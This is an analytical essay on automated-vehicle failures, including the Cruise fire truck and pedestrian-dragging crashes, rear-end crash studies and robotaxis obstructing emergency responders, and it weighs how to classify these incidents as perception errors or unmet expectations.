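According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), the car identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, and identified the siren as soon as it could be distinguished from the background noise. Buildings at that corner hide approaching vehicles until they are very close. The truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made it harder for the software to work out its path. The car recognised the risk of a collision and braked, but could not avoid the truck.

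If this account is right, the car detected the truck about as early as the buildings allowed, and better perception would have changed little. The software let the car continue towards a blind corner while a siren was sounding, and then failed to forecast the truck's path.

Cruise did not publish how many seconds passed between the car identifying the siren and the truck coming into view. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 37 feet each second. If the software had four seconds' warning, the car had time to stop, but the software did not stop it. If the warning was only half a second, a better siren detector might have prevented the crash.

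The fire crew had good reason to expect the car to stop. ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023) pointed out that California law requires drivers to yield to an emergency vehicle approaching with lights and sirens, so the expectation was normative. It was also empirical, because drivers who hear a siren usually stay where they are even when they have a green light. A firefighter at the scene told CBS News that the car did not yield, and according to another account from the crew, it seemed to have "lurched". ABC7 News also noted that a fire department must make sure an intersection is clear before its truck goes through, which matters for blame but doesn't make the crew's expectation unreasonable.

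The incident is best classified as an unmet expectation, both empirical and normative. This classification is provisional because all the evidence of what the car detected comes from Cruise, which had an interest in reporting that its sensors worked.

Some indirect evidence also suggests a mixed failure. Two months later, Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023) listed software changes. Some concerned prediction and planning. The cars became better at predicting whether, and how fast, a fire truck would run a red light, looked for earlier places to stop, and slowed to 70% of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren whose source they couldn't yet see. Cruise was also working on perception, so that the cars would recognise more types of siren and do so faster. It attributed these changes to talks with the emergency services and didn't link them to this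 crash, so they don't show which weakness mattered on August 17.

ABC7 News filmed another fire truck at the same intersection the next afternoon. Other drivers had already pulled over, but a Cruise car came to a complete stop only after the truck had passed it. This suggests the slow response was not a one-off, though Cruise published nothing about what the second car detected.

### Testing a published incident table

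*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented incidents in which automated vehicles stopped in bad places or responded poorly to people. It labels each one as a failure of perception, planning or control, or of two of these. Its table has 11 rows, of which five come from a single California legislative hearing in April 2024 and one is about a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire truck. Control appears in seven of the labels, planning in six and perception in five. The paper gives no explicit test for choosing a label, and most of its incident descriptions are one or two sentences long.

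One of the incidents is the crash that Cruise described incompletely to regulators. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Tandon and colleagues label the incident "Perception & Control". This label is unusually easy to check because Cruise commissioned an outside investigation and published the results. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a detailed timeline based on those results.

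| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane. The car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software drops its track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
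| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would avoid any contact |
| −0.25 | The software issues steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The procedure gives different results for different parts of this event. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour during the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It was tracking her correctly and had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived, so perfect perception would not have changed its behavior. But California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down, or do whatever else is needed to protect them. Koopman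 considers the acceleration inconsistent with that rule, which makes it an unmet normative expectation. On its own, the acceleration would have harmed nobody and probably left no public record.

The first impact involved both a perception error and an unmet expectation. The software lost track of the pedestrian at a critical moment, but it had also not responded to the collision developing in the next lane while it was still detecting both parties clearly. The technical investigators counted the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the car's lane as a contributing factor.

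Perception error explains only part of the dragging. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car would presumably have stayed put if it had registered a person underneath it. But the software also had good evidence that its picture of the scene was unreliable. Someone it had been tracking had disappeared next to a collision, and the car had then hit something itself, yet it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again.

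Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from a remote operator. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The dragging therefore also involves both an unmet expectation and a perception error.

Tandon and colleagues are right about perception, but "control" is hard to defend because the car carried out its plan to pull over. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, although an error in the car's map helped to set off the second movement. "Perception and planning" would fit better. Tandon and colleagues also write that a sudden stop caused more harm in what appears to be the same crash, but Koopman's timeline shows that the car did the further harm by moving again after it had stopped.

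Another row describes an automated vehicle that blocked emergency vehicles and prevented police from responding to a mass shooting. Tandon and colleagues label it "Control & Planning", but the first improvement they recommend is better detection of emergency vehicles, a perception task, so either the label or the remedy is incomplete. They use the label "Perception & Planning" for a similar case from Austin in 2026, in which a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance near a shooting. The table includes nothing about what either vehicle detected, so we can't determine from this evidence whether either case was an unmet expectation or a perception error.

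Two rows describe cars that moved off during a police stop. In San Francisco in 2022, police pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. It moved forward briefly after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Tandon and colleagues label this "Control". They use "Perception & Control" for the other row, in which a witness at the 2024 hearing described a car that "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop". The two rows may describe the same event.

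In either case, the car might have failed to register that the police had stopped it. Or it might have registered the stop and moved to a spot the software rated as safer, which would have violated the officer's expectation that a stopped driver will stay put. The short summaries don't show which happened, or why only one of the labels includes perception.

These problems hardly weaken the paper's main argument that stopping is often not a safe response and that cars need to interact better with people. But because of them, counting the labels can't reliably show, for example, that control causes more trouble than perception.

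### Where perception ends

A more basic objection is that recognising a raised palm as a command to stop, or some parked vehicles and a hose as an emergency scene, is itself a kind of perception. On this view, a car that registers the officer's arm but not the command has not really perceived what is going on. Most unmet expectations would then be higher-level perception errors, and the distinction between the two would be artificial.

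Tandon and colleagues lend this view some support, since they discuss gestures and the authority of police officers under the heading of perception. One system they review recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.625 seconds. Its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures. Even with that response time, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour would cover about 23 feet before the system recognised a gesture.

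The objection is right that no natural boundary exists. Reed disagrees with Khan and colleagues about prediction, for example. But a conventional boundary can still be useful if different people can apply it in the same way.

The procedure counts a mistake as a perception error if the car misidentifies something a person could label in a recording without deciding what the car should do. A person could label an officer's raised palm as a stop signal, so a car that misreads it makes a perception error. If the car classifies the signal correctly and drives on, it leaves an expectation unmet. A person could also label a fire engine, a hose or a line of cones, and a car that registers all of these but drives through the gap between them has made a poor decision.

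This test also helps classify the police traffic break near San Francisco. A labeller would mark several slow police cars and an opening beside them. "Do not use the opening" is a conclusion about how to drive, not a label for anything in the picture. If the Waymo correctly registered the patrol cars and the opening, its attempt to pass would count as an unmet expectation.

Some incidents can involve both a perception error and an unmet expectation. Tandon and colleagues quote a complaint that automated vehicles "drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires", and label it a perception failure. That label is plausible for the wires, which are thin and hard to detect. It is less obviously right for the emergency scenes, because a car may have detected every vehicle there and still treated the space between them as an ordinary road.

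The distinction matters mainly because a car can recognise a gesture correctly and still respond to it wrongly. Suppose an officer waves a car through a red light and the software classifies the gesture perfectly. The car still needs a rule that the officer outranks the light, and a policy for when it is only 80% sure that the person waving is an officer and not a pedestrian greeting a friend. Tandon and colleagues recommend that perception systems pass on their confidence about both the gesture and the person's authority, so that the planning software can decide whether to override its usual rules. That recommendation only makes sense if recognising an instruction and deciding to follow it are separate steps.

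The objection is stronger for systems in which one neural network turns camera images directly into a path. Such a network may contain no explicit description of the scene that an engineer could correct before rerunning the system. Engineers can still alter the input, for example by making the officer's arm easier to see, and check whether the car's behaviour changes. But this test is less conclusive, so more events would have to count as mixed or undeterminable.

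### Why many records cannot settle the matter

Outsiders have the most trouble finding out what the vehicle detected. Crash narratives mainly describe movements and contact, and a word such as "yielding" is already the company's interpretation of why the car was stopped. The California forms that Alam and colleagues studied often lacked even the speeds and positions needed to judge whether a stop was reasonable.

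Disengagement reports describe what caused each disengagement, which should make them more useful, but companies had no standard categories to choose from and often reused the same wording. Khan and colleagues found only 238 distinct descriptions in 8,216 reports for 2022, and 304 in 6,562 reports for 2023. They warn that their categories generally describe what the system did inadequately, not the root cause. Control's share of the distinct descriptions rose from 11% in 2022 to 28% in 2023, largely because of Bosch, an engineering company that was new to the data in 2023. Bosch supplied about 45% of that year's distinct descriptions and blamed control in most of them.

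With the vehicle's own data, an investigator could answer more questions, but not all of them. A log is good evidence of how the software represented the scene, but that representation may be wrong. In the dragging case, the software registered a side impact but the camera footage showed otherwise, so an investigator who relied on the software's entry would have misunderstood the crash. Reed warns that a vehicle's data may not capture the causes of an event fully or even partly, and recommends looking for outside evidence such as security cameras, smartphones and other vehicles' sensors.

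Few events are investigated as closely as the dragging case, and nobody commissions such an investigation when a robotaxi holds up a bus. A law firm's 109-page report and an 86-page technical analysis were published because the crash and Cruise's handling of it became a scandal. Even there, the published version conceals which direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her, and leaves the time at which the Nissan stopped uncertain by more than half a second.

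Evidence about expectations is scarce for a different reason: hardly anyone collects it. California's old collision form had no field for what the other driver expected the automated car to do. The driver who touched the Waymo's bumper at 3 miles an hour could have cleared up much of that case in a sentence or two, but the published narrative contains only the company's side.

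## Caution that other drivers do not expect

Rear-end collisions are the most common type of crash involving automated cars, and the other driver usually runs into the automated car. One explanation is that the automated car starts to move, then stops again to yield, when the driver behind expects it to keep going.

Andriola and colleagues quote a narrative that is a clearer example of this sequence than the 3-mile-an-hour crash discussed earlier. A Waymo waiting at a red light began to move when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic that was also entering the intersection. A passenger vehicle behind it touched its rear bumper at about 5 miles an hour.

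The driver behind had good reason to think the Waymo was leaving, because the light was green and the Waymo had moved. A driver making the same turn also has to look away from the car ahead to watch oncoming traffic. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites an average brake reaction time of 1.13 seconds. At 5 miles an hour, a car travels about 8 feet in that time, so even an attentive driver will hit a Waymo that has just stopped less than 8 feet ahead.

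The Waymo was probably right to yield, since a turning car normally has to give way to oncoming traffic. Its false start caused the problem by creating an empirical expectation that the car then violated. Waiting at the line until the way was clear would have been just as safe and would not have encouraged anyone to follow it.

### Early evidence from California

The pattern appeared early in public testing. Automated cars in California had 31 collisions between the start of 2016 and some time in 2017, and in 13 of them another road user rear-ended the car, according to Transport Topics' *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*. Two of Waymo's early prototypes were hit less than a month apart at the same intersection in Mountain View, both after stopping to yield before a right turn.

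Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019. Rear-end crashes made up 62% of them, and in 35% the automated car was yielding to someone before the collision. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. It also identified rear-end collisions while turning at signals as a theme.

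Such proportions can't show whether automated cars are hit more often than other cars. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) addresses this by comparing rates per mile. Other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. The human figure comes from a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers with cameras and sensors in their own cars, so it includes light bumps that nobody would report.

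Part of this gap comes from where the cars drove. The human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial areas. Waymo's rate was 10.4, mostly from driving in quiet Mountain View, while Cruise's was 43.6, from driving in downtown San Francisco.

Goodall found that automated cars were more likely to be hit when stopped than when moving, so he thought their choices about where and when to stop were a more plausible cause than unusually hard braking. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) gives some support to the braking explanation, since the odds that a crash was rear-end were 49% higher if the automated vehicle was slowing down. Both studies concern test cars running software now many years old.

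### Crashes as sequences of events

Andriola and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared 555 automated vehicle crashes with 39,270 crashes between human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicle data came from California crash reports from 2014 to 2023 and NHTSA reports from 2021 to 2023. The researchers used only Waymo and Cruise reports, to limit differences in how companies write them, and removed duplicates and crashes in manual mode. The human-driven data came from a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2021, restricted to urban areas in the western states. With sampling weights, the restricted sample represents about 4.7 million crashes.

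The researchers converted each narrative into a chronological list of events, using 52 types such as "stop", "yield" and "change lanes". The human records already contained coded events, of 123 types. They then measured how different any two crashes were by edit distance, the smallest number of additions and deletions needed to turn one list into the other. Replacing an event counts as two changes.

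Take the most common sequence among right-turn crashes:

turn right → stop → yield → other vehicle makes contact

Compare it with the most common sequence among crashes where the automated car had simply stopped:

stop → other vehicle makes contact

Deleting "turn right" and "yield" from the first list gives the second, so the distance is 2. The right-turn crash is also at distance 2 from a crash coded "merge left → stop → yield → other vehicle makes contact", because only one event has to be replaced and a replacement counts as 2. A crash coded "go straight → hit object" shares no events with the right-turn crash, so the distance is 6 (four deletions and two additions).

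The next step was to group similar crashes with a method called k-medoids. It chooses k actual crashes as centres, assigns every other crash to the nearest centre, and keeps changing the centres to reduce the total distance. To choose k, the researchers calculated a silhouette score for each crash,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from crashes in its own cluster and b is its average distance from those in other clusters. A score near 1 means that the crash fits its cluster well. The best average scores came with 13 clusters for automated vehicles and 16 for human-driven ones, which the researchers sorted into 12 kinds of situation.

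The method records the order of events but not the time between them, so it can't distinguish a sudden stop from a long wait.

### What the Wisconsin study found

| Feature of the crash | Automated | Human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 68.5% | 34.9% |
| A vehicle was stopped beforehand | 26.3% | 13.3% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 6.6% | 28.7% |

When a vehicle was stopped before a crash in the automated data, it was the automated one in 93.8% of cases.

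The clearest evidence of hesitation comes from turns. The two turning clusters contain 76 of the 555 crashes, and 88.9% of the right-turn crashes and 83.3% of the left-turn crashes were rear-end crashes. Human drivers who crashed while turning most often had angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another coming from a different direction. Human turning sequences also lacked the "stop" and "yield" events that were typical of the automated ones. But only 20 of the 76 crashes exactly match the full sequence of turning, stopping, yielding and being hit from behind.

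Another 31.4% of the automated crashes fall into two groups in which the car in front was slowing down or had stopped. Not all of these crashes involved hesitation. In many crashes in the slowing group, a vehicle was waiting for a passenger, which suggests a badly chosen stopping place. In the stopped group, the second most common sequence was another vehicle reversing into the automated car, which doesn't happen because the other driver expects the stationary car to drive off.

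The share of crashes that involved turning fell in the later years of the data, while the share in the slowing and stopped groups stayed about the same. Andriola and colleagues suggest that the companies improved how their cars turn. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of crash became more common. Collisions with objects and scrapes in narrow streets did grow as a share of the total, and the researchers suspect this was because the cars were becoming more aggressive or companies were testing in harder places. The paper's text and main table are inconsistent about whether Waymo or Cruise had most of the right-turn crashes, so the study doesn't show whose cars hesitated more.

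### The claim that surprise causes over 80% of crashes

Andriola and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their introduction. They write that in the "vast majority" of automated vehicle crashes, "over 80%", the other party was at fault and the underlying cause was that the automated vehicle did not behave as people expected. Their source is Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*.

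Dixit and colleagues list only 12 crashes, from October 2014 to February 2016. They judge that the automated vehicle was not at fault in 11, and that "most" of those could be attributed to the other driver expecting the vehicle to behave differently. They don't give a percentage for surprise or explain how they knew what the drivers expected. The 80% may loosely describe how often the other party was at fault, which was 92% of the time.

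The individual crashes don't support the claim well either. For surprise to explain more than 80% of the 11 crashes, it would have to explain at least nine. In one crash, a Cruise car sideswiped a stationary vehicle just after its test driver had taken over. Another appears to be a crash that Andriola and colleagues quote, in which an Audi rolled through a stop sign into a Google car. They reasonably present it as a human violating the automated car's expectations. The drivers in all nine remaining crashes would therefore need to have been surprised, and the table of crashes has no information about what any of them was thinking.

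### Other explanations for the rear-end crashes

The Wisconsin results may partly reflect how the data were collected. Until 2025, companies had to report nearly every contact, while the data on human drivers include only crashes reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) estimated the effect of this difference by reading the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of all the crashes, but for only 14% of those in which the automated vehicle was stopped.

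So about six in seven crashes involving a stopped automated car would probably not have entered the human-driver database. Applying these percentages to the Wisconsin data would cut the share of automated-car crashes with a stopped vehicle from 26.3% to about 17%, compared with 13.3% for human drivers. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that reporting rules account for much of the gap.

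The human crashes also include some from urban freeways, because Andriola and colleagues selected them only by region and urban setting, while Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years. Vehicles that stay on city streets will have a larger share of their crashes at intersections, however well they drive. Andriola and colleagues acknowledge that exposure probably differs between the two groups.

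The narratives are also the companies' own accounts. The researchers coded similar descriptions in the same way to reduce the resulting bias, but they couldn't recover anything the companies had left out.

Some of the other drivers may have been provoking the car. In one cluster found only in the automated data, both vehicles were stopped, often at a red light, before the one behind rolled forward into the automated car. The share of these crashes grew over time. Andriola and colleagues link them to people's attitudes to the technology and report many narratives in which road users tried to damage or disable a car. A deliberate crash does not result from a mistaken prediction, and a crash caused by distraction probably doesn't either, but it is rarely possible to tell these cases apart from the narratives.

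### A comparison with matched reporting

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tries to correct for some of these problems. Like the Wisconsin researchers, Jang examines what kinds of crashes occur rather than how often, so the analysis needs no mileage data and can include every company. Jang started with 3,773 federal filings and removed duplicates and out-of-scope events, leaving 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. Of these, 828 fell within 2021 to 2024, the years covered by the national human sample. Either 456 or 576 of those were driverless, depending on the definition.

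A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each narrative and assigned it one of the crash types used in the human data. Jang then used two standards to select crashes serious enough to compare with police reports. One was an objective minimum, such as an injury or an air bag deployment, and the other was a written test of whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang counted a difference as real only if it appeared under both standards.

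Two differences passed the test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. The first result fits the idea that automated cars are cautious when turning. A car that waits for a large gap will seldom be hit from the side by oncoming traffic, though it may sometimes be bumped from behind. Waiting would usually be safer overall, since side impacts tend to be much worse than minor bumps from behind.

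The turning result is less certain than the other because the federal data have no field for checking how the model coded these crashes. Jang tested it by counting every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as a turn across someone's path. The automated share was still lower than the human share in the main comparisons, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive.

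Jang compared how often automated vehicles hit another vehicle in rear-end crashes with how often they were hit. The ratio is 1 among human drivers, since every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Among driverless vehicles it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit.

Jang took this ratio from the form's fixed fields because the language model was unreliable at identifying which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle was the one that hit the other, but the model classified it that way in only seven. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the way operators frame their accounts. The Wisconsin sequences depend on similar narratives, so they may also understate how often the automated vehicle hit the other one.

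A ratio of 0.121 could mean that automated cars are hit unusually often or that they rarely hit anyone. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, driverless Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. Those rates are 9% and 60% of the human rates, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, close to Jang's ratio. The imbalance therefore comes mainly from Waymos seldom hitting the car in front. Caution does not seem to make them more likely than human drivers to be hit from behind in a crash that someone would report to the police.

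This finding appears to contradict Goodall's, but he counted every contact and studied older test vehicles. Driverless cars might still get bumped very lightly more often than human-driven cars, or the software might have improved, or both. An average across all rear-end crashes could also hide a higher rate in particular situations, such as turns.

Jang also looked at whether the automated vehicle was stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, it was stationary 64.7% of the time, compared with 6.3% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In rear-end crashes, it was stationary less often than human-driven vehicles, 52.1% against 64.6%. If odd stops caused most rear-end crashes, one might expect automated vehicles to be stationary more often. This test is weak, however, because a car that is still braking doesn't count as stationary, and the data don't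 include why a stationary car had stopped or for how long.

### Hesitation on video

Video can supply the timing that crash reports lack. *The Halting Problem*, a paper by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, analyses 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). It examines short sequences in depth and does not try to count how often events occurred.

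The cars often stopped for no apparent reason. According to the summary in *Walking with Robots* (2026), other road users then could not tell whether a stopped car was yielding to them. Some cars appeared to be waiting for another driver but started to move just as that driver did. Researchers have found similar problems with robots that move among pedestrians.

Drivers negotiate through movement. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) explains that changes in speed and position can make an offer to another road user, accept one, or show urgency. If two cars reach a four-way stop together and one stays still for a second or two, the other driver usually takes that as an offer to go first. An automated car may be standing still only because its software hasn't yet found an acceptable path. When it finds one and pulls out, it seems to the other driver to be taking back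 its offer. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown calls showing intentions through speed a fundamental driving skill that computers struggle with.

The footage makes the hesitation theory more credible because it shows the false starts and unclear pauses that would mislead a driver behind. But people tend to upload videos of strange events, so the collection can't show how common such events are.

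### More assertive cars

Developers have known about the problem for years. Karl Iagnemma, then head of the self-driving company NuTonomy, said in a Transport Topics article that people break rules "in a safe and principled way" and that automated cars might have to do the same. Waymo was already using simulations to teach its cars to inch forward at flashing yellow lights.

By 2025, it was obvious to people in San Francisco that Waymo's cars had become more assertive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver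 would.

Some passengers were pleased. One woman who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos used to avoid taking them downtown because she had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thought they manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better.

People outside the cars were less happy. When Marc Schreiber walked over a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end. A driver watched two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop, a Waymo went at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display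 Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

These are anecdotes, and they may partly reflect how unusual it was to see a Waymo drive assertively. Still, they suggest that assertive driving surprises drivers behind the car less but people in front of it more. A driver waiting behind a hesitant Waymo mostly has an empirical expectation that it will go. A pedestrian in a crosswalk also has a normative expectation that the car ought to wait, and is much easier to injure. Waymo argues that assertiveness makes its cars more predictable. That may be true for drivers, who can compare the cars with other traffic, but Schreiber was used to the older, more timid Waymos and was surprised by the change. A software update can change how a whole fleet behaves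 before the people around it have had time to adjust their expectations.

It will be hard to tell from federal data whether the new style has reduced rear-end crashes. The Wisconsin data end in 2023, and Jang's comparison with human drivers ends in 2024. Since June 2025, NHTSA's $1,000 threshold has excluded many bumper touches, so reported rear-end crashes could fall even if the cars hesitate just as much. California's older collision forms had no such threshold, so they are better suited to the question.

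## Emergency vehicles and people directing traffic

Drivers have stricter duties around police, fire crews and ambulances than in ordinary traffic. They must clear a path for an emergency vehicle, keep out of the area where crews are working, follow an officer's gestures even when these contradict a traffic light, and move their car when someone in authority tells them to. Most drivers do these things and the law generally requires them, so the expectations are both empirical and normative. NHTSA (2026) reminded the industry in a July letter that a human driver who impedes an emergency operation can face fines and even jail.

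Responders in several cities have complained that robotaxis fall short on all four counts. Most public accounts come from the responders themselves, and companies have published little about what their software detected, so outsiders can usually only infer what went wrong inside the vehicle.

### Clearing a path

A driver who hears a siren behind them should pull over and stop. Stopping without pulling over can be worse than driving on, especially on a narrow street. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that fire engines have ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo, and that "the Waymo realizes our sirens are on but stops." Crews drive around the car if there is room.

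If Elias is right about what the car detects, this is an unmet expectation, because the software recognises the siren and then stops the car without pulling in. But a Waymo would stop for any large vehicle facing it at close range, with or without a siren. Only the company's logs would show whether the software had identified a fire engine and searched for somewhere to pull in.

Elias said the department held 31 internal documents about such incidents. An officer writes each one and sends it to a deputy chief, who raises the incident with the company. The city's complaints go back to at least 2023, when a Cruise car also collided with a fire truck. Tandon and colleagues cite complaints from San Francisco's transport agency and others about robotaxis that blocked fire stations, entered emergency scenes and behaved unpredictably near crews. Responders also had to follow complicated steps to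 take over a car manually.

People disagree about the trend since then. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that he had seen improvements over the last couple of years. Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* describes a private meeting in which responders were more critical. Both views could be accurate, since a growing fleet can cause more obstructions in total even if each car causes fewer per mile.

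After a 2026 shooting in Austin killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a robotaxi stalled in the middle of the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to the scene, according to Tandon and colleagues. It stayed there until first responders took the wheel and moved it. AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* reports that Austin officials discussed a driverless vehicle that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, probably in the same incident.

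Waymo answered the responders' complaints in general terms, saying that it valued their feedback, had made improvements because of it, and had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders in person. That answer doesn't explain why a car would stop in front of an ambulance and stay there, so it is still unclear whether the software failed to recognise the ambulance or found no acceptable way to clear its path.

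A partial obstruction is harder to judge. In late May 2026, local media in Texas reported that a Waymo in Dallas had partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If the trucks could squeeze past at walking pace, they lost some seconds, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

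### Staying out of the scene

Emergency scenes often have no marked edge in the first few minutes. Crews park at odd angles, run hoses across the road and leave gaps for vehicles that have yet to arrive. Human drivers understand that these gaps are reserved for others.

Adam Wood, a retired San Francisco firefighter, told a California Senate committee in March 2026 that automated vehicles had "pulled to the middle of an active shooter scene and shut down" and had blocked fire hoses. The quotation comes from Citizen Portal's *First responders say robotaxis can block emergency access* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, and includes no incident date or company name. It shows what kind of event worries firefighters but lacks the detail needed to classify the incidents.

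The car in Wood's description failed twice. It entered a place it should have avoided, perhaps because it treated the open space between police cars as ordinary road, and then it stopped there. The stop suggests that the software had detected a problem by that point but had no better response. A person who drives into a police operation by mistake usually reverses out or follows the nearest officer's orders.

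### Following gestures

Drivers must stop for an officer's raised hand even when the light is green. According to AI Directory, an Austin police leader said that Waymo's cars often don't respond to officers' hand signals, despite what the company had told first responders. Nobody has published a count of how many signals the cars obeyed, so the failure rate is unknown.

The company and the police could both be describing what they have seen. Software may handle a clear, standard gesture in daylight, which developers can demonstrate to visitors. It may still fail in the situations officers mostly meet on a night shift, such as signalling with a torch in the rain or pointing at one car in a line of five.

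Police also direct traffic without hand signals, as in the traffic break near San Francisco on November 6, 2026. The Waymo there had presumably detected the patrol cars, since it moved back into line when they closed the gap. Nobody gestured to it, so recognising standard gestures would not have helped.

### Moving when told

In August 2025, an automated vehicle got stuck close to an active grass fire near Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. A human driver who has stopped in the wrong place can move within seconds when told to. Cortese was promoting a bill on the subject, and his office's short account doesn't name the company or explain why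 remote staff couldn't help.

The half-hour delay happened because the officer had no quick way to give the car an order. Better driving software might have kept the car away from the fire, but it would not have shortened the delay. Firefighters in San Francisco can scan a QR code on a Waymo to report that it is in the way. "It does work at times," Elias said, "but other times, it doesn't."

Responders have also had trouble reaching companies by telephone. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, responders trying to call automated vehicle companies reportedly waited as long as 53 minutes. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said that a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed both its help for the cars and its answers to the responders' hotline. Waymo and the city largely agreed about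 what had happened, and also that first responders were removing too many disabled robotaxis.

### Why human authority is difficult for the software

Driving software normally works from a map, the traffic code and the signals it detects. An officer's instruction can override all of them, but only for a few minutes and at one spot. Tandon and colleagues point out that police may stop vehicles in the middle of an intersection or send them down a lane that drivers don't normally use. The software must then suspend some of its rules and keep the rest. For example, if an officer waves a car over a double yellow line, the car must still avoid a cyclist on the other side.

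The software must also decide whether the person waving has any authority. Let p be its confidence that the person does. Let F be the cost of following someone who turns out to have no authority, and let I be the cost of ignoring someone who does. Following the gesture has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + I)

Suppose that driving through a red light on a stranger's instruction is nine times as bad as ignoring a real officer. A car should then go only if it is more than 90% sure that the person waving it through is an officer, so a car that is 80% sure should stay where it is. If an ambulance is behind the car, and ignoring an officer becomes as bad as obeying a stranger, the threshold drops to 50% and the same car should go. These numbers are invented, but they show that the software needs to estimate what is at stake for other people as well as recognise gestures.

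Planning software may lack such an estimate. The simplified cost formula given near the start includes the car's own delay but not the delay it causes others. A stationary robotaxi breaks few rules and is unlikely to hit anything, so waiting scores well even if an ambulance is waiting too. Engineers could add a heavily weighted term for delay imposed on emergency vehicles, and some companies may have done so, but companies don't publish their cost functions.

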